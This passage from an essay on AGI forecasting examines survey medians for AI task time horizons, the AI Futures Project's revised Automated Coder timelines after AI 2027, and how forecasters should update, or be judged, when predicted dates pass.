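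A shorter-term question from the same survey will show sooner whether the panel is too cautious. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80 per cent reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the recent trend continues, models will reach eight hours around March 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a task AI would manage by the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. METR published a result of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

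The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress, but in its forecasts the yearly chance of an Automated Coder also falls after 2030, as the scaling-window argument predicts. In mid-2026 its model gave a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent. On his figures, the yearly chance is about 23 per cent until January 2030 and 13 per cent over the next five years, so if no Automated Coder has arrived by 2030, the chance of one by 2035 is 50 per cent, the same as in Todd's scenarios.

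The fall partly results from how the model works. The AI Futures Project was asked whether another year of data would make the group more certain. It replied that it might become less certain if AI seemed further away, because compute and the research workforce grow more slowly in later years and the remaining probability is spread over more years.

An Automated Coder is well short of AGI. Until mid-2026, the group hadn't made clear whether its forecasts were of what would actually happen or of what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. It now says they assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible. Someone who agrees with Halstead's 60 per cent but sees a 20 per cent chance that war or politics will prevent an Automated Coder before 2030 should therefore put the overall chance at 48 per cent.

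Whitfill and colleagues make their forecast depend on compute, but they predict time horizons and give no probability of AGI. Prediction platforms could fill this gap by asking forecasters for two probabilities of AGI by the end of 2035, one if growth in the world's AI compute has slowed by 2031 and one if it hasn't. The difference would show how much forecasters think compute matters, years before anyone could score the forecasts.

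### Are missed dates being explained away?

Sceptics suspect that forecasters who expect AGI soon will never admit a mistake, and that when 2030 passes they will either move their dates back five years or claim that whatever AI exists by then is AGI.

A recent example supports the suspicion. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. When the group later published a model with dates around 2031, one reader told it that it had lost some trust by changing its dates. The reader also asked whether anyone could test the new model before an Automated Coder arrived or 2031 ended, and suggested that named forecasters commit to small, dated milestones.

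The group told another reader that its authors' median forecasts were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The defence is fair, but few readers would remember those medians when the title contains a year.

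Forecasters have also moved their dates in both directions, rather than only postponing them. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* found that people mostly moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, later ones in 2025 and earlier ones again in 2026. Everyone in its sample who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). So many changes in the same direction suggest that forecasters react to the same news and perhaps to one another.

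Forecasters can also be right to move a date back when their assumptions haven't changed. In the example with 12 orders of magnitude, the median date for AGI is mid-2035 when viewed from the end of 2026. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the median becomes early 2041, nearly six years later, though only four years have passed. Without a slowdown, the median would have moved back by only about two years, from mid-2032 to mid-2034. The change is honest if the forecaster announced in advance that the later date would be the one to expect if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2030.

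A forecaster should still lose some credibility for a miss, and more if they were more confident. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives a 60 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2030 while the other gives 10 per cent. If AGI doesn't arrive, the first had given that outcome a 40 per cent chance and the second 90 per cent, so trust in the first should fall from 50 per cent to about 31 per cent. If the first had instead given AGI a 40 per cent chance, as Todd does for the fast scenario, trust in them would fall only to 40 per cent. One missed date is weak evidence against anyone who wasn't very confident, but repeated misses are much stronger evidence.

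The AI Futures Project usefully tests its forecast more than once, by writing down a detailed path and later estimating how fast events are moving along it. By mid-2026 it judged that events had moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 per cent of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028. But the project grades its own work, and between assessments it dropped some older predictions and revised its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research when the scenario began. An assessment by an outsider using a fixed list of predictions would be more convincing.

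### What to write down before 2029

A forecaster who wants a fair test should publish the following before growth in compute slows:

- a definition of AGI, with a named person or panel to decide whether a system meets it
- the range of effective compute that AGI might need, and how likely each part of the range is
- the delay they expect between slower compute growth and slower progress
- the chance of AGI by the end of 2035, both with and without a slowdown
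- which capabilities, if AI has or lacks them in 2030, would change their estimate of the distance
- how they will identify the cause of a slowdown, and which causes would stop the clock

The fourth item lets others work out in advance how much each outcome should count. Suppose compute slows as expected and AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. A supporter of the scaling-window argument who accepts the example would give a 15 per cent chance of AGI in the next three years. A rival who thinks AI has taken over the research, and will keep effective compute growing 12-fold a year without the extra chips, would give 42 per cent. AGI by the end of 2033 would therefore favour the rival by nearly three to one, while no AGI by the end of 2035 would favour the supporter by about two and a half to one.
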